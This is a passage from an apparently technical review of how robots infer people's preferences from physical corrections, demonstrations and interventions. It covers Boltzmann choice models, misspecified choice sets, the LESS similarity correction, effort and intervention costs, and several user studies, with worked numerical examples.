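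P(c | θ, C) = exp(β θ·Φ(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β θ·Φ(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. If an option could lead to several trajectories, the formula uses their average reward.

| Feedback | Choice set | Behaviour that each option maps to |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Every possible trajectory | The trajectory itself |
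| Correction | Every change Δq to the arm's current position | The planned path, bent to include that change |
| Improvement | The robot's path and one improved path | The path itself |
| Switching off | Switching off or doing nothing | Stopping on the spot, or the planned path |

The mapping for corrections is the deformation rule from the 2017 model. Taken literally, the choice set includes every position the arm could reach, whether or not this person could push it there. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot may get such a set wrong because nobody lists the options. Their formula has no effort penalty, although they note that one would be easy to add.

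The choice set also determines what the robot can learn from feedback. When a person demonstrates a route to a goal, the robot learns that reaching the goal is good, since many of the alternatives don't reach it. The robot can't learn this from a correction, because the deformation rule keeps both ends of the path fixed, so every alternative reaches the goal too.

Jain and colleagues used the "improvement" interpretation in coactive learning. It has the smallest useful choice set, and it is safe in the example above because the robot's belief in "nearer" stays at 0.5 if it compares the press only with leaving the arm alone. Wang used such comparisons to infer where people wanted a seven-joint arm to place an object. The results depended heavily on how finely the robot divided each correction. Treating the whole corrected path as better than the whole planned path gave an average error of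 0.70, measured by the divergence between the robot's beliefs and a narrow bell curve around the true goal. Comparing the two paths at 30 matching points reduced the error to 0.07. These figures come from a neural network that was also given the true goals during training, so a robot with only a few pushes to learn from on a new task would probably do worse.

### Five kinds of wrong choice set

People may also overlook an option that they could physically choose. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper packet. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets concludes that they like flashy packaging.

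The researchers sort these errors by how the robot's assumed set of options overlaps with the person's real set, and by whether the person could have chosen the best option across both sets. They leave out cases where the person chooses an option outside the robot's assumed set, since the robot would detect those and could switch to a safe default.

They tested each class on 24 pairs of randomly generated choice sets, using four simulated grids with patches of lava. The simulated person demonstrated the best route in their own set. The robot interpreted this demonstration twice, once with the true set and once with the wrong one. Regret is the reward the robot lost by using the wrong set. It can be negative because a wrong set sometimes happens to move the robot's belief towards the truth.

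| Class | Robot's assumed set | Could the person choose the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Omits some real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds options the person lacks | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Omits some and adds others | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds options the person lacks | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Omits some and adds others | No | 2.059 |

B3 did by far the most harm on average, because it is the only class in which the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set. In one case, the simulated person had two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. A robot whose set included both routes and some better ones correctly inferred that the person disliked lava, though it also inferred that they liked long routes. When the robot's set omitted the route the person rejected, the chosen route was the longest in the set and had the most lava, so the robot concluded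 that the person liked both lava and long routes.

The average for B3 depends on a few trials with very high regret. The median regret was 0 in every class, and the worst B3 trial, with a regret of 24.7, accounts for half of the class's mean. The choice sets were also random. In a separate test with a more realistic bias, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed that they had also considered stopping elsewhere to avoid the lava. The regret was 0.67.

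The opposite values for A1 and A2 follow from a short proof. If the person would make the same choice from either set, swapping the two sets reverses the sign of the regret. The average regret is therefore zero when every pair of sets is as likely as its reverse. Robot designers can't count on this average, because there is no reason to expect real errors to be symmetrical. For example, a robot that always assumes people can push the arm anywhere will always err in the same direction.

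### Is it safer to assume too few options?

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large set, which makes B3 less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. They imagine someone with limited control of a joystick who tries to carry coffee upright but can't avoid spilling at least 75% of it. A robot that thinks this person could have spilled less will conclude that they wanted to spill.

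The next table uses invented numbers for this example. At first, the robot assigns equal probability to the person wanting to keep the coffee in the cup and wanting to spill it. Each 25% spilled lowers the reward by 1 if the person wants to keep the coffee, and raises it by 1 if they want to spill it. The person can spill only 75% or 100%, and spills 75%.

| Spills the robot thinks possible | Class | Belief in "wants to keep the coffee" |
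|---|---|---|
| 75%, 100% (correct) | None | 0.73 |
| 75% | A1 | 0.50 |
| 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% | B2 | 0.12 |
| 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% | B3 | 0.05 |

Jonnavittula and Losey prove that if a person always makes the best available choice, a robot that considers options the person didn't have can become certain of a false reward. A robot that leaves out options the person did have at worst keeps its initial belief, as long as it considers what the person actually did. This is because the best option in a large set is still the best in any smaller set that contains it.

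The guarantee doesn't extend to people who choose noisily, so underestimating someone's abilities can also mislead the robot. Suppose someone with full control wants to spill the coffee. At β = 1, they will stop at 75% about a quarter of the time, and a robot that considers only 75% and 100% will then raise its probability that they want to keep the coffee to 0.73.

The two papers also disagree about how overestimating the set of options affects the robot's confidence. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that it makes the robot at least as confident as it should be, and usually too confident, whereas Freedman and colleagues found that it tended to make the robot less confident. The proof assumes that the person chooses perfectly, so an extra option can only rule rewards out. If the person chooses noisily, an extra option can also weaken the leading hypothesis. Suppose a push is worth 2 if the person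 wants the cup lower and 0 if not, and the only alternative is worth 0 either way. The push raises the robot's belief in "lower" from 0.5 to 0.64. If the robot adds a second push to the set, worth the same as the first in both cases, the belief rises only to 0.58. This may explain the difference, because Freedman and colleagues' sets contained only routes that were the best for some possible reward, so the extra options were often strong. Jonnavittula and Losey found overconfidence in their simulations even with noisy people, so whether confidence rises or falls appears to depend on which options the robot adds.

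Their practical advice is easier to reconcile. A robot that only assumes alternatives the person really had can only make an A1 error, which had a mean regret of 0.04. A robot that assumes too many alternatives risks a B2 error, which had a mean regret of 0.228. A small set becomes dangerous if it also includes something the person couldn't do, since that can turn the error into B3. A designer who wants to underestimate the person's options therefore needs a way to find alternatives that the person could almost certainly have produced.

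### Building alternatives from what the person did

Waiting for people to show their full range would take too long. If a person has just two options whose rewards differ by 1, and β is 5, Jonnavittula and Losey calculate a chance of at most 29% that they will show the worse one even once in 50 demonstrations. Instead, the robot generates alternatives from each demonstration, on the assumption that anyone who managed the demonstration could also have managed something similar or simpler. It does this in three ways:

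- It adds small random deformations, as if the person's hand had slipped.
- It looks for a similar trajectory that needs fewer or smaller inputs, by minimising ‖ξ − ξ′‖² plus a penalty on the total size of the inputs.
- It looks for a similar trajectory with steadier inputs, by replacing that penalty with one on the changes from each input to the next.

This uses effort differently from the general model. The likelihood has no effort penalty, but the robot fills the choice set with actions that would have been easier. For the person who pressed the arm down, the alternatives would be lighter, shorter or shakier presses, and the set would exclude the impossible pull from the far side.

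The simulations covered four tasks with different limits on the person. In one, the person steered around lava but could see only a short distance. In two others, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, they couldn't change their input often. In the last, they guided three cars through an obstacle course but could control only one at a time. Across these tasks, the robot that used generated alternatives inferred what people wanted from flawed demonstrations, while a robot that assumed people could do anything was overconfident.

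Ten students then used a two-axis joystick to teach a seven-joint Franka arm. They had to drop rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle without being able to rotate the gripper, stack a marker while the arm moved erratically, and carry coffee with a cup that tilted whenever the arm moved across the table. After three to five demonstrations per task, the robot that assumed people could do anything copied their mistakes, while the full method learned more accurate weights and had lower regret. The full method also beat a robot that used only the random deformations, and participants rated it higher than both alternatives (p < 0.01).

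The researchers designed all three tasks so that no participant could do what they wanted, which is the situation the method is meant for. The study therefore doesn't measure how much worse the method performs when a skilled person spills on purpose. Jonnavittula and Losey also acknowledge that the ways of generating alternatives need tuning, possibly for each task.

The same approach can handle pushes as well as demonstrations. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) trains a reward model to score a person's corrected trajectory above noisy deformations of it. These deformations are all local, so the robot doesn't assume that the person considered and rejected a completely different path. In the joystick study, though, random deformations alone were not enough to show what people meant.

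Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, avoid choice sets. Their robot learns only how close each state in a demonstration is to the goal, ignores the actions the person used to get there, and then looks for faster routes. On a real arm, it picked up and placed an object in 12 seconds, while a robot that copied the joystick demonstrations took 100. The method suits tasks in which only the goal matters. If someone took a cup the long way around a laptop, it could not distinguish a deliberate detour from one the joystick forced on them.

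### Two routes that are really one

Even if every option in the set is available, the robot can go wrong by counting nearly identical options separately. Under Luce's rule, the ratio between the probabilities of two options doesn't depend on what else is in the set, a property called independence from irrelevant alternatives. Suppose a cup can pass an obstacle on the left or the right and the person likes both routes equally, so each has a probability of 1/2. If a third route is added, a centimetre away from the one on the right and just as good, the probability of going left falls to 1/3, although the person is still deciding between left and right. McFadden warned of the same weakness for options that share unobserved attributes.

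This affects what the robot learns as well as what it predicts. Suppose left is better than right by 2 under one hypothesis and worse by 2 under the other, and the robot's choice set has one route on the left and ten near-copies on the right. At β = 1, if the person goes left, the robot's probability that they prefer left rises from 0.5 to 0.97. If they go right, its probability that they prefer right rises only to 0.63. Both figures would be 0.88 with one route on each side, so the robot learns too much when the chosen route has few similar alternatives and too little when it has many.

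Trajectories vary continuously, so each one has near-copies, and a wide gap on one side of an obstacle holds more of them than a narrow gap on the other. In practice, a robot can't add up every trajectory, so it uses a sample, which may be lopsided by chance.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, proposed dividing each trajectory's weight by the number of similar trajectories around it:

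P(ξ) ∝ exp(θ·Φ(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ̃)

The sum runs over all trajectories ξ̃ in the set, including ξ itself. The similarity s depends on how far apart two trajectories are in their features:

s(ξ, ξ̃) = exp(−‖Φ(ξ) − Φ(ξ̃)‖² / 2σ²)

up to a constant that cancels. It is 1 for trajectories with identical features and close to 0 for very different ones, and the bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. In the example with three routes, if the two on the right have a similarity of 1 to each other and 0 to the one on the left, the sums are 1 for the left route and 2 for each right route. The probabilities become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the extra route no longer draws people to the right. If the similarity between the two right routes is only 0.5, the probability of going left is 0.43.

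To test this on people, the researchers showed online participants a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group chose between a route on the left and an equally long one on the right (a third, worse route served as an attention check), and 47.5% went left. The other group, of 37 people, had two additional routes of the same length on the right, and 41% went left. The Boltzmann model, adjusted for the first group's slight preference, predicted 23%, which differed significantly from the observed 41% (p < 0.05). LESS predicted 47.5%, which did not differ significantly from it (p = 0.4).

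This is good evidence against the plain Boltzmann rule in this situation, but weaker evidence for LESS. With 37 people, the true share going left could plausibly be from about 25% to 57%. People also favoured one of the three right-hand routes, which neither model predicted.

Twelve people then demonstrated three tasks on a JACO2 arm, and the researchers checked whether the robot reached the same conclusion from ten different random samples of alternatives. In the task of keeping a mug away from a laptop, LESS was more consistent than the Boltzmann model with samples of 10, 30 or 100 trajectories. There was no significant difference with 300 or 1,000, so larger samples can partly make up for not using LESS. When the researchers pooled all twelve demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. Bobu and colleagues suggest that it relied mostly on the few demonstrations with unusual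 features, which would make it consistent whether or not those demonstrations were typical. The researchers could not measure accuracy because they did not know the participants' true weights. In simulations, where the true weights were known, each model learned better than the other when the simulated people behaved as it assumed.

The price of the repair is that someone has to define similarity. If σ is tiny, no two trajectories count as similar, and the formula turns back into the Boltzmann rule. The same thing happens if σ is huge, because then all trajectories are equally similar and the sums cancel. Bobu and colleagues choose σ automatically, by finding the value under which the sampled trajectories fit a smooth density best. (Their printed formula includes each trajectory's similarity to itself, which would drive σ to zero, so a working version has to leave that term out.)

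The robot's features also affect which routes it treats as similar. A robot with no feature for distance from the person may treat two routes as copies when one passes much closer to the person's face. In one simulation, LESS still beat the Boltzmann model when the robot lacked two of the features that the simulated people used to judge similarity. However, those people made choices according to LESS, and the missing features had no effect on their reward.

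### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Sometimes the choice set omits a whole type of correction. A person who finds the arm too close to their laptop can push the arm away or move the laptop. Ngui and colleagues point out that some preferences have nothing to do with the arm's path. If someone wants the cup on the table to stay away from the laptop, they can't express that by pushing the arm.

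Their method learns from such edits by treating each one as a feature trace, as in FERL. It doesn't model effort or compare the edit with others the person could have made. The researchers note that a person who stops moving an object as soon as the scene is acceptable might reveal how much the preference matters to them compared with the effort of moving it, but they leave learning weights from such edits to future work.

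Adding edits, such as moving an object, to the choice set changes what the robot infers from an ordinary push. In an invented example, a person pushes the robot's arm away from both a laptop and themselves. Before the push, the robot considers it equally likely that the person is worried about the laptop or about themselves. The push improves the task by 2 and takes 1 unit of effort either way. Moving the laptop would also improve the task by 2 if the person is worried about the laptop, but by 0 otherwise.

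| What the robot assumes about moving the laptop | Belief that the laptop is the problem |
|---|---|
| It was not an option | 0.50 |
| It was an option and took no effort | 0.30 |
| It was an option and took 3 units of effort | 0.48 |

If the laptop was easy to move, someone worried about it would probably have moved it, so a push on the arm suggests another reason. If the laptop was heavy or plugged into the wall, the robot can learn almost nothing from the push about the person's reason. The usual effort penalty can't distinguish these cases. It measures torque at the robot's joints, which is zero when a person moves a laptop, so the robot would treat every change a person makes to the surroundings as effortless.

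Jeon and colleagues have a general model for this kind of decision, which they call meta-choice. The person first picks a type of feedback, with probability proportional to exp(β₀V), where V is the average task reward they can expect from that type. Then they choose an option within it. In a simulated grid, the person could correct the robot's route or switch the robot off. When every correction led through lava, the person switched the robot off, and a robot that took the rejected corrections into account assigned a higher probability to lava being bad. When the person corrected the route instead, the robot learned that reaching the goal was important.

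The model did better than one that ignored the person's choice of feedback type, and its advantage grew with β₀. But when the simulated people picked the type at random, a robot that assumed they had picked it deliberately did badly. Jeon and colleagues advise dropping that assumption for people who don't seem to choose carefully. They also suggest that effort matters most in the choice of type, because one type of feedback may be much harder to give than another.

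No user study has yet shown how people choose between moving the arm and moving the objects around it. Ngui and colleagues plan to study this next. People's choices may depend on what they think the robot can learn from. Someone who doesn't know that the robot takes the laptop into account may never consider moving it, and the robot should then leave that option out of the person's choice set.

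## When and how often people step in

A person can also choose not to push the arm or move the laptop. The squared effort penalty predicts this choice poorly because it penalizes small pushes very little. Halving a small push roughly halves its benefit but quarters its penalty, so under the model some push is worth making for any error, however slight. A robot that takes the model literally expects anyone who is at all dissatisfied to intervene, and it treats an untouched arm as approval.

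### A fixed cost for stepping in

In the cup example, the person wants the cup to pass D further from the laptop, and k sets how much they mind a miss. Their best push improves on doing nothing by

k²D²/(2(k + 2λ))

which is positive unless D is zero. But real people also have to look up, reach out and break off whatever else they were doing. Suppose this takes a fixed cost c, however hard they then push. They step in only if the gain is larger than c, which means that

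D > √(2c(k + 2λ))/k

With k = 10, λ = 5 and distances in metres, the gain is 2.5D². If c = 0.1, the person doesn't correct any error under 20 cm. Once they decide to push, c doesn't change how far they push, because it is the same for every push.

| Person's λ | Smallest error they correct (cm) | Their smallest push (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 |
| 15 | 28.3 | 7.1 |

Without the fixed effort penalty c, the weaker person (λ = 15) pushed the cup 5 cm when they wanted it moved 20 cm. With c included, they leave the cup where it is, and a robot whose model omits c infers that they are content with its position.

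The last column suggests that a fixed effort penalty could be detected from a gap in the sizes of people's pushes. With λ = 5, nobody makes a push smaller than 10 cm. A penalty proportional to displacement also stops people from correcting small errors, but they make tiny pushes when the error is just past the threshold. Noise would blur the gap but might not hide it.

Suppose someone wants the cup 15 cm further away, but correcting it isn't worth the effort, so they never touch the arm. A robot without c treats each moment without a push as a push of zero. If β = 20 and its prior is centred on D = 0 with a standard deviation of 10 cm, ten such moments reduce the standard deviation to 3 cm, which leaves the true target five standard deviations away. A robot that knows c infers only that the error is under 20 cm. Its standard deviation falls to about 9 cm and stays there, however long the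 person goes without pushing. Under the 2017 update rule, the robot infers nothing from these moments, because without a push there is no change in the features to learn from.

A fixed effort penalty also makes a push stronger evidence, because someone who is already content is even less likely to push. In the three-option example with the mug, adding a fixed penalty of 1 to both the gentle and the hard push means that a gentle push raises the robot's belief in "wants it lower" from 0.5 to 0.86 instead of 0.75. Leaving the arm alone lowers that belief from 0.5 to 0.23 instead of 0.13.

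Quiet moments are also far from independent, because a person who is reading a book at one moment is probably still reading at the next. Without the fixed effort penalty, a robot that counts ten quiet moments separately lowers its belief in "wants it lower" to less than one in a hundred million. If it allows a 20% chance that the person wasn't watching during any of them, the belief falls only to about 0.4.

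A person has more reason to step in if they expect the robot to learn from the correction. Someone who wants the cup moved 15 cm gains 0.056 from their best push, which is less than c = 0.1. If they expect the push to make the robot get the next run right, they gain a further 0.11, and the push becomes worthwhile. Not stepping in is therefore stronger evidence of satisfaction when the person believes the robot learns.

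### Do people step in only when the robot is failing?

Methods that learn from corrections commonly assume that people step in only when the robot is about to make a mistake. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 60 people in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Each person supervised a seven-joint Kinova arm through 64 attempts to put a coloured shape into the matching hole, and could take hold of the arm at any time. The arm was on course to succeed in 75% of attempts for half the participants and in 25% for the other half.

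The researchers also varied whether the arm's motion was predictable (short and efficient), legible (exaggerated so that an observer could tell early where the arm was going) or illegible (heading first towards the wrong places). They told participants that the robot was learning from them and that its successes would earn them a bonus, but the robot followed fixed paths and everyone received the full bonus.

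| What people did | Robot that usually succeeds | Robot that usually fails | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left a failing attempt uncorrected | 2.8% | 11.3% | <0.0001 |
| Corrected a succeeding attempt | 9.8% | 2.0% | 0.017 |

People sometimes intervened when the robot was succeeding. With a robot that was usually right, they did so in about one in ten of these attempts. They also stepped in earlier with this robot than with one that usually failed. When the motion was legible, they took hold of the usually correct robot with 16% of the path left, compared with 4% for the other. When the motion was predictable, the figures were 14% and 5%. Legible motion did not significantly improve people's judgement of whether a correction was necessary.

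Wang and colleagues had expected people to trust the better robot and give it more leeway, and a fixed effort penalty c for intervening leads to the same prediction. If a person thinks the arm will fail with probability p, and stepping in would prevent a loss L, they should step in once pL exceeds c. For the robot that usually fails, p is high from the start, so people should have corrected it sooner and missed fewer of its failures.

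The researchers suggest that people held the better robot to a higher standard than the worse one. Tiredness seems a less likely explanation. The worse robot had three times as many failures for people to fix, but people missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second (p = 0.0095), and tiredness should have had the opposite effect.

The lack of a correction was therefore weaker evidence of success for the robot that usually failed. It made 48 failing attempts per person, of which people missed about five, and 16 successful ones, which they nearly always left alone. Roughly a quarter of its uncorrected attempts were therefore failures, compared with about 1% for the better robot. (The paper's own figures for this share do not fit its other rates.) However, almost a quarter of the corrections to the better robot, about 5 out of 20 per person, changed attempts that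 would have succeeded. A robot should account for its own record when interpreting people's behavior, giving less weight to the lack of a correction if it usually fails and less weight to a correction if it usually succeeds.

Wang and colleagues also compared effort, measured from the torque people applied, with how precisely the correction placed the shape. The two had a weak positive correlation in every condition. They take this as support for the usual assumption that people trade precision against effort, but the support is limited. The correlation suggests that more effort tends to give a better result, but a person who ignored effort completely could produce the same pattern. To show a trade-off, an experimenter would have to make corrections require more effort and see whether people settled for less precision.

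### Learning from a threshold

A robot can learn from silence if it has a model of the point at which people step in. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, proposed one for a car that drives itself while an expert watches. The expert considers some combinations of situation and action good enough and takes over as soon as the car leaves that set. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, give a fuller account, in which the robot learns a score V for each action a in each situation s. With signs flipped so that higher is better, the score has to satisfy three conditions:

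- V(s, a) ≥ b for what the robot did while the expert left it alone.
- V(s, a) < b for the last stretch before the expert took over.
- V(s, a) > V(s, a′) when a is the expert's action during the takeover and a′ is any alternative.

The threshold b can be any number, and the researchers set it to zero. Training penalises the robot in proportion to how far it violates each condition. The car learned from scratch to avoid collisions with about one minute of expert control.

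This method learns whether an action is acceptable, but not how good it is. In the cup example, the robot would stop improving once its error was under 20 cm. Spencer and colleagues accept this because they want a robot that nobody needs to correct. The method is less attractive if people stay silent because pushing is hard for them, since the weaker person would be left with errors of up to 28 cm.

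The designers also have to choose how long the "last stretch" is. A skidding car goes from acceptable to unacceptable in a moment, but an arm can head for the wrong hole from the start. People supervising the robot that usually failed often waited until it had almost reached the hole. If the stretch is short, a robot trained on their corrections would label most of the movement toward the wrong hole as good enough.

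Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, replace the sharp threshold with a probability and give the cost of stepping in its own symbol. In their model, the person can't see the robot's next action in advance, so they compare what they would do with what they expect the robot to do:

P(step in | s) = Σ_a π_H(a | s) · F(Q(s, a) − Q̄_R(s) − c)

Here π_H(a | s) is the Boltzmann probability that the person would choose action a, Q is the long-run value of an action, and Q̄_R is the average value of what the person expects from the robot. F is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the person's action is better than the expected one by c, they step in half the time. With a noise level of 1, the rate rises to 84% if the advantage is one unit larger and falls to 16% if it is one unit smaller.

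The robot can use this formula without knowing Q because, under the Boltzmann rule, the difference in value between two actions equals the difference in their log probabilities. The researchers can therefore train one network to choose actions as the person would and another to represent what the person expects from the robot. Training uses moments both with and without an intervention.

On four simulated tasks, the method did at least as well as every rival, but these tests favoured it because the simulated people decided when to step in according to the same model. On a real robot arm that had to put an octagonal block through a tight-fitting hole, the method reached an 80% success rate after four rounds of three runs each, while the other methods hardly improved. In a study with ten people, who controlled the arm 30 to 40% of the time, the method predicted their interventions better than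 an ordinary neural network did, and better than always guessing that they would not step in.

None of this measures how much effort stepping in takes. Korkmaz and Bıyık set c by hand for each task, at values from 3 to 150, and in the simulations they tuned it so that interventions occurred less than 30% of the time. They also assume that people accurately predict what the robot will do, which they acknowledge needs further study. Even if people do, the model has trouble explaining the shape-placing results. In the model, expecting more from a robot raises Q̄_R and makes intervention less likely, but people were quicker to correct the better robot. The model could fit this behaviour only if c were lower for that robot, as though people were less willing to overlook its errors.

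### What the moment of intervention reveals

If people step in for a reason, the timing should help a robot work out what they want. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) studied this in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, using data from 120 people doing the same shape-placing task, with 3,585 corrections in 7,435 attempts. They first trained a neural network to predict whether and when a person would take hold of the arm, based on seven features of the motion, such as how directly the arm was heading for the right hole. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on a single feature, a Boltzmann measure of whether the path was still efficient.

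Across 200 random splits of the data, the network with seven features predicted interventions better than the one that used only inefficiency, especially once the researchers included late corrections. No single feature was decisive. The result shows that inefficiency alone doesn't explain when people act, but it doesn't test the full Boltzmann model for pushes, because the single-feature network had no penalty for effort or for stepping in.

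The researchers then used the predictions in reverse to infer the person's goal. A place on the board is more likely to be the goal if someone with that goal would have stepped in at that moment. They combined this timing evidence with where the person took hold of the arm and which way they first moved it. For corrections in the first 90% of the movement, the combination located the goal better than timing alone or position and direction alone. When they included later corrections, the combination did worse than position and direction alone. Timing also added nothing once the person had let go, because people usually released the arm very close to the goal.

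Timing is most useful when a robot is meant to help before the correction ends, and then only if the person acts early. Most people didn't act early. Wang used the same data but kept only corrections in the first 90% of the movement, which left 876, about a quarter of the total.

For those 876, Wang also learned from what the robot did before anyone touched it. One version assumes that the value of the robot's behaviour keeps falling until the person steps in. Another assumes that it rises to a peak and then falls. The next table also includes the point-by-point comparison of corrected and planned paths.

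| Assumption | Error in inferring the goal | Error in predicting the time of intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Value falls steadily before the intervention | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Value rises, then falls | 0.24 | 1.11 s |
| Corrected path is better than planned path | 0.07 | 1.18 s |

The path people supplied was better evidence of where they wanted the shape, and the movement before it was better evidence of when they would act. A model that kept separate scores for the two kinds of evidence did about as well as the best method on each task, and significantly better than an adaptation of MILE on both (p < 0.001). It also worked about as well for people whose corrections were not in its training data.

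Two of the details bear on the Boltzmann model. Using scores linear in the features, like the task reward θ·Φ, made goal inference much less accurate, with errors of 2.10, 2.57 and 1.57 for the three rows. When Wang shuffled the order of the scores before an intervention, five of the six methods predicted its timing less accurately. People seem to respond to how a movement develops, whereas MILE uses only the current state.

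Neither analysis separates corrections of failing attempts from corrections of succeeding ones, although people made both kinds in this task. This could matter because the assumption that value falls is doubtful if the arm was heading for the right hole. The timing predictions also come only from attempts that ended in a correction. They estimate how long a person will take to step in, assuming someone does, so a robot can't use them to interpret an attempt that nobody corrects.

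### Pushes that make sense together

One correction is often not enough, and the usual way to handle several is to multiply their likelihoods as if the person had chosen each one independently. This can lead to mistakes, as in Li and Canberk's example, where two robot arms are carrying a full bag of groceries to the wrong side of a table and a person can push only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm towards the correct side squeezes the bag, and pushing the second restores its shape. Taken alone, the first push suggests that the person doesn't mind crushing the groceries.

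In this example with invented numbers, the robot is unsure whether the bag's shape matters to the person. At each of two moments, the person can push one more arm across or do nothing, and each push takes 0.5 units of effort.

| Arms moved to the right side | Task reward if shape matters | Task reward if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One | −2 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The person pushes both. At β = 1, a robot that considers each push separately gives the first a probability of 0.08 if shape matters and 0.62 if it doesn't, so its belief in "shape matters" falls from 0.5 to 0.11. The second push has probabilities of 0.97 and 0.62, which raises the belief only to 0.16. The robot ends up fairly sure that the person doesn't care about the bag, even though pushing both was the best choice for someone who does.

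Li and Canberk apply the exponential rule to the whole series of n pushes instead. Each push bends the path that the previous one left, and the score of the series is

S(θ) = Σ δ^(n−i) θ·Φ(ξ_H^i) − λ Σ ‖u_H^i‖²

where ξ_H^i is the path after push i. The number δ, between 0 and 1, makes earlier paths count for less than the final one. They still count for something, because people usually won't crush the bag even briefly just to save a push. The second sum is the usual effort penalty, which lowers the probability of any θ under which some of the pushes were unnecessary.

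With δ = 0.2, the series of two pushes in the example has a score of 0.6 if shape matters and 1.2 if it doesn't. Among the four things the person could have done over the two moments, this series has a probability of 0.62 if shape matters and 0.42 if it doesn't. The belief in "shape matters" rises to 0.60, because someone who didn't care about the bag might well have stopped after one push.

Li and Canberk replace the normaliser with the value of the best possible corrections. The likelihood becomes exp(S(θ) − S*(θ)), where S*(θ) is the highest score that any series of n pushes could have earned under θ. They search for it by choosing the times of the pushes at random and using a gradient method to find the best forces for those times. This approximation loses some information. In the example, pushing both arms is the best series under either hypothesis, so the belief would stay at 0.50,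 which is still much better than 0.16.

Researchers compared their method with one that treats corrections as independent and one that looks only at the final path. In an online simulation, 15 people used arrow keys to redirect either one robot or a pair that had to keep formation. With one robot, the final path was about as informative as the whole series of corrections, because people could fix nearly everything, but it was much less informative with two robots.

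Nine people then corrected two real Franka arms carrying a grocery bag, five times each. The robot chose the right objective from three candidates in 82% of cases when it used the whole series of corrections, 53% when it used only the final path, and 31% when it treated the corrections as independent and multiplied their likelihoods. The independent method was no better than guessing, which would have been right a third of the time. It sometimes started well but became less accurate as more corrections arrived.

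The researchers chose a task in which no single push could satisfy the person, so the gap would probably be smaller for one arm carrying one cup. Their score also accounts for only one kind of dependence between pushes, where a person plans them to complement each other. If one misjudgement leads to several wrong pushes, the robot still counts it several times, although the discount δ gives the earlier pushes less weight.

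### From one corrected point to a whole path

How often people have to step in also depends on how far the robot extends each correction. *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections* (Zhang and Dragan, 2019) studies a robot that must infer the rest of a person's intended path after the person moves one waypoint. The inferred path depends on how the robot measures the distance between two paths. The Euclidean measure moves only the corrected waypoint, as does setting A to the identity matrix in the deformation formula, while other measures also move the neighbouring waypoints.

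In simulations and a user study, Zhang and Dragan found that these other measures could better capture what people intended, particularly when there was little clutter around the robot. The robot then learned a more accurate objective, and people had a better opinion of it. This supports bending the path smoothly around a push, as the 2017 model does. Clutter may reduce the benefit because a change that suits one waypoint can move neighbouring waypoints into an obstacle.

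A robot can also avoid guessing the whole intended path and conclude only that the person preferred their correction to something else. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, by Mehta and Losey, trains neural networks to do this without a list of features. For each correction ξ_c and each alternative ξ̂, training raises

exp(R(ξ_c)) / (exp(R(ξ_c)) + exp(R(ξ̂)))

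where R is the learned reward. Besides deformations of the correction, the alternatives include the part of the robot's path that the person replaced. Complete demonstrations are compared with deformations in the same way, and when people rank several of the robot's paths, the rankings supply comparisons directly.

Suppose that someone who wants the cup moved 20 cm stops at 10 cm to save effort. Preferring 10 cm to the robot's plan implies only that D is more than 5 cm, which is true. But the robot also learns to prefer 10 cm to nearby alternatives such as 12 cm, which this person would have liked better. This second comparison pulls the estimate towards 10 cm, the same mistake as assuming that λ is 0.

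The comparison with the plan is much more informative if the robot knows the penalties for effort and for stepping in. Accounting for effort alone raises the minimum for D to 10 cm, as before, and a fixed penalty c for stepping in adds c/(kd) for a push of size d. With k = 10 and c = 0.1, the minimum becomes 20 cm, which is exactly what the person wants. The fixed penalty raises the minimum most when the push is small, because the benefit of even a small push must outweigh the whole penalty.

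Mehta and Losey first tested their method on simulated people who each gave six pieces of feedback. An even mixture of demonstrations, corrections and rankings led to lower regret than using only one or two of these types. It also matched a Bayesian method that knew all the relevant features (p = 0.548). Fifteen real people then taught a Franka arm one of three tasks: carrying a cup close to the table, keeping away from the person, or scooping and pouring. The method had lower regret than all three rival learning methods at keeping away from the person, and lower regret than two of them on each of the other tasks.

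Those methods also had to learn without features, but in another simulation Mehta and Losey compared their method with two that use features, coactive learning and FERL. When the robot knew every relevant feature, the new method was no better in any task and clearly worse than both at keeping a cup upright. With one feature missing, it outperformed both at keeping the cup upright and at avoiding a laptop, even though FERL received ten extra demonstrations to learn the missing feature. Learning the reward from comparisons alone therefore seems most useful when designers can't anticipate what people will correct.

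The method assumes that people's feedback is, on average, better than the alternatives. This assumption fails when someone consistently can't do what they want, for example because they can't reach the far side of the table. Mehta and Losey suggest that rankings could help, since a person who can't push the arm all the way across can still say which of two paths gets closer. A robot would have to work out which kinds of feedback are biased for each person, which Mehta and Losey leave to future work.
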